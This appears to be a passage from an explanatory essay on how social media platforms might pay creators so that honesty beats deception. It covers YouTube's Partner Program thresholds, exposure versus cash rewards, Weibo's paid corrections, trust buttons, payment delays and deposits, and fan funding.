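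Current members of YouTube's Partner Program will stay eligible for advertising revenue, but Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Updates Partner Program Terms & Shorts Payout Rules* reports that they will face activity checks and a monthly minimum for Shorts earnings.

According to Hutchinson, YouTube vice-president Amjad Hanif said the change was meant to ensure that creators in the programme earn a meaningful amount. That is a different aim from preventing deception. However, YouTube says on its help page that the thresholds help it judge whether a channel follows its policies, and that it reviews each applicant. A channel that has been watched more may give reviewers more to examine.

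The threshold itself favours whatever people watch. If misleading videos again get 3.6 times as many views as accurate ones of the same length, an honest creator would reach only about 2,200 hours with the same number of videos that would bring a deceptive creator 8,000. An honest channel with 5,000 hours would qualify today but not in February.

A higher threshold could still encourage honesty by making a banned channel harder to replace. In the earlier example, a creator who loses a page pays $100 for a new one and waits a month before earning again. Deception brought in $1,300 a month at a 50% chance of detection. With a two-month wait, that falls to $975, just below the $1,000 that honest work earns. But at a 10% chance of detection, deception would still earn about $1,660. Deceptive channels would also reach the threshold sooner if they attract more views, and someone with a spare channel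 already in the programme wouldn't have to wait at all.

Requiring a minimum number of views for payment favors popular creators, and it helps honest ones only where the platform is already good at catching deceptive ones. YouTube could count only watch time that viewers rate highly in surveys toward the minimum, which would at least screen out channels that disappoint people.

### Exposure or cash

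Platforms can reward a creator with more recommendations or with money. Chen and colleagues work out which is cheaper for the platform. Suppose 1,000 extra views are worth $5 to a creator, mainly through sponsorship, and the platform could earn $3 by showing those viewers advertisements instead. Recommendations are the cheaper reward, because the platform gives up $3 to provide $5 of value. If the views are worth only $2 to the creator, the platform should pay the creator $2 in cash and show the advertisements.

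If each extra view is worth less to a creator than the last, the platform does best by rewarding most creators with exposure alone. Above a certain level of ability, it stops adding exposure and pays cash. When advertising becomes more profitable, the platform pays more cash and shows people fewer unwanted posts. Chen and colleagues point out that regulators who restrict targeted advertising could therefore lead platforms to push more unwanted posts to motivate creators.

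The creators in the model can't deceive anyone, so it doesn't show which reward is better for honesty. Cash does have one practical advantage, because a platform can withhold it while someone checks a post but can't take back views the post has already received.

### Weibo pays for corrections

A platform can pay people to expose false posts instead of paying honest creators more. Weibo has done this since 7 May 2025. Users can write annotations that correct or add context to someone else's post, and each one that Weibo approves can earn 5 to 50 yuan (roughly $0.70 to $7). The amount depends on how misleading the post is, how far it has spread, and how prompt and useful the annotation is. If the post was earning advertising revenue and has harmed the platform, then under Weibo's rules, the annotator receives all of that revenue. Only the first approved annotation on a post earns anything,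 and each account can be paid for at most three a day.

For the first 90 days, *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* gives these daily averages, with 90% uncertainty ranges for the difference:

| Measure | Expected without pay | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active contributors | 22.1 | 37.7 | +71% (35% to 118%) |
| Annotations written | 32.0 | 76.6 | +140% (85% to 220%) |
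| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.52 | 3.52 | None (−0.24 to +0.24 points) |
| Annotations displayed | 6.6 | 5.5 | −17% (−38% to +19%) |

A language model scored the quality. The researchers had no comparison group and projected the expected figures from earlier trends, so anything else that changed in May 2025 could have affected the results. When they repeated the analysis with false starting dates, the growth in contributors and annotations still stood out.

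Of the 42,853 annotations in the whole sample, which runs from August 2023 to July 2026, the researchers saw only 7.9% displayed beside a post. The figure records what was visible when they collected the data, so Weibo did not necessarily reject the rest. About 35% of annotations referred to posts that were no longer accessible. Some authors may have deleted their posts after a correction, in which case the correction worked. Where the post was still accessible and its status was clear, the figure was 12.6%. The sample is also incomplete. It contains about 17 annotations a day from the months before the payments began, while Weibo said it was receiving about 200.

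Annotating other people's posts is hard work, and the pay doesn't always reflect that. One contributor estimated that an annotation takes at least three to five times as long to write as an ordinary post. Another received thousands of hostile comments. Ten percent of contributors wrote 76% of the annotations.

For honest creators, the most promising part of the scheme is the transfer of advertising revenue, because it takes money from the person who posted the falsehood and offers the largest rewards for correcting the most profitable falsehoods. If the misleading water post earns $360 and the accurate one $100, the misleading post earns less on average once the chance of an approved correction exceeds 72%. But a creator might post a lie from one account, correct it from another and keep the money. Weibo reviews annotations and punishes abuse, though its announcement doesn't mention this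 trick.

The researchers had no payment records, so nobody outside Weibo knows how often revenue has been transferred. They also measured only what correctors did, not whether other users posted fewer falsehoods.

### Buttons for trust

*Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation* (Globig, Holtz and Sharot, 2023) describes six online experiments with 951 participants that tested a reward that costs almost nothing. The experiments added "trust" and "distrust" buttons to the usual "like" and "dislike". People's use of the new buttons distinguished true posts from false ones better than their likes did. They also shared more true posts relative to false ones when their own sharing earned trust and distrust.

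Unlike most research on engagement, this work measured truth directly. Its results are consistent with those of the simulation in which Ceylan and Wood rewarded people for sharing accurate posts. But the participants shared posts in an experiment and had no income or following at stake.

A platform could go further and pay creators for trust minus distrust. Suppose 2% of each post's readers press either "trust" or "distrust", and 95% of the presses on the accurate water post are "trust". That post has 100,000 views, so its net score is 1,800. The misleading post has 360,000 views, but if only half its readers believe it, trust and distrust cancel out and it earns nothing. It earns more than the accurate post only if more than 62.5% of its readers believe it. Under payment by views, it earns 3.6 times as much as the accurate post, however many readers believe it.

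So trust buttons should help against lies that many people see through. People would also try to manipulate them once money depended on them. The groups that traded replies on X could just as easily press "trust" on each other's posts, and political opponents could press "distrust" on accurate reporting they dislike.

### Weaker, later or refundable pay

If the platform can't measure honesty, it could make pay depend less on performance, as in the home-repair job where any bonus for punctuality backfires. Whether this helps depends on the mix of creators. In the earlier model of quality and deception, with pay at 1, a careful creator, with a high cost of deception, gave users a benefit of 0.5, while a careless one, with a low cost, did harm of 1. Halving the pay halves both the benefit and the harm. This helps users if there are fewer than two careful creators for every careless one, and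 hurts them if there are more.

The German YouTube study found that real creators also produce less when they lose their pay. A flat fee would not reward each extra view, but the platform would have to choose who receives it. If it chose the creators with the most views, creators would again have a reason to chase views.

Delaying payment keeps the incentive to work while giving people time to check posts. Suppose a platform holds a post's earnings for a month and cancels them if someone shows that the post was false. The misleading water post is then less profitable than the accurate one only if the chance of exposure within the month is above 72%, as with Weibo's transfers. Delay does deter people who intend to abandon an account, since they can't collect the money and leave before anyone checks.

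A refundable deposit would make weaker detection sufficient. If the creator also loses a $500 deposit when caught, the expected profit from the lie, with *c* as the chance of exposure, is:

360(1 − c) − 500c = 360 − 860c

The deceptive creator's expected profit falls below the honest creator's $100 once the chance of exposure, c, exceeds about 30%. If the platform also wrongly penalizes 1% of accurate posts, the honest creator's expected profit drops to $94, and the required chance of exposure rises only to 31%.

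This is only arithmetic. The deposit would be a serious obstacle for honest people with little money, since it is more than the average paid Facebook account earned in all of 2025. A platform could build up the deposit by holding back part of a creator's first earnings, so that nobody has to pay in advance. It would also need a quick and fair appeal, since a wrongful penalty would cost the creator $600 instead of $100.

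### Letting audiences pay

Creators can also ask their audiences for money. Twenty supporters paying $5 each bring in $100, as much as the accurate water post earned from 100,000 views. A creator with a small, loyal audience therefore has less need to attract strangers with alarming headlines. The misleading water post earned $360. Its author would need 72 people to pay $5 each to match that, which is a lot to expect from readers who saw the page once.

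YouTube makes fan funding easier to start than advertising. A channel can apply for fan funding with 500 subscribers, three public uploads in the last 90 days and 3,000 hours of watch time in the past year, according to YouTube. YouTube is keeping these thresholds in 2027. From February, a new channel with 5,000 hours of watch time will be able to take money from its fans but not from advertisers.

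The Patreon study by Andres and colleagues showed that creators turn to their audiences for financial support when advertising income is at risk, but they still need views on YouTube to find supporters. Deceptive creators can also raise money this way.

Paying supporters, like survey respondents, judge a creator by their own beliefs. Someone convinced that officials are hiding water contamination may pay $5 a month for further warnings. Members-only posts are also harder for fact-checkers to see, so a health channel could give sound advice in its public videos and promote a false cure to paying members.
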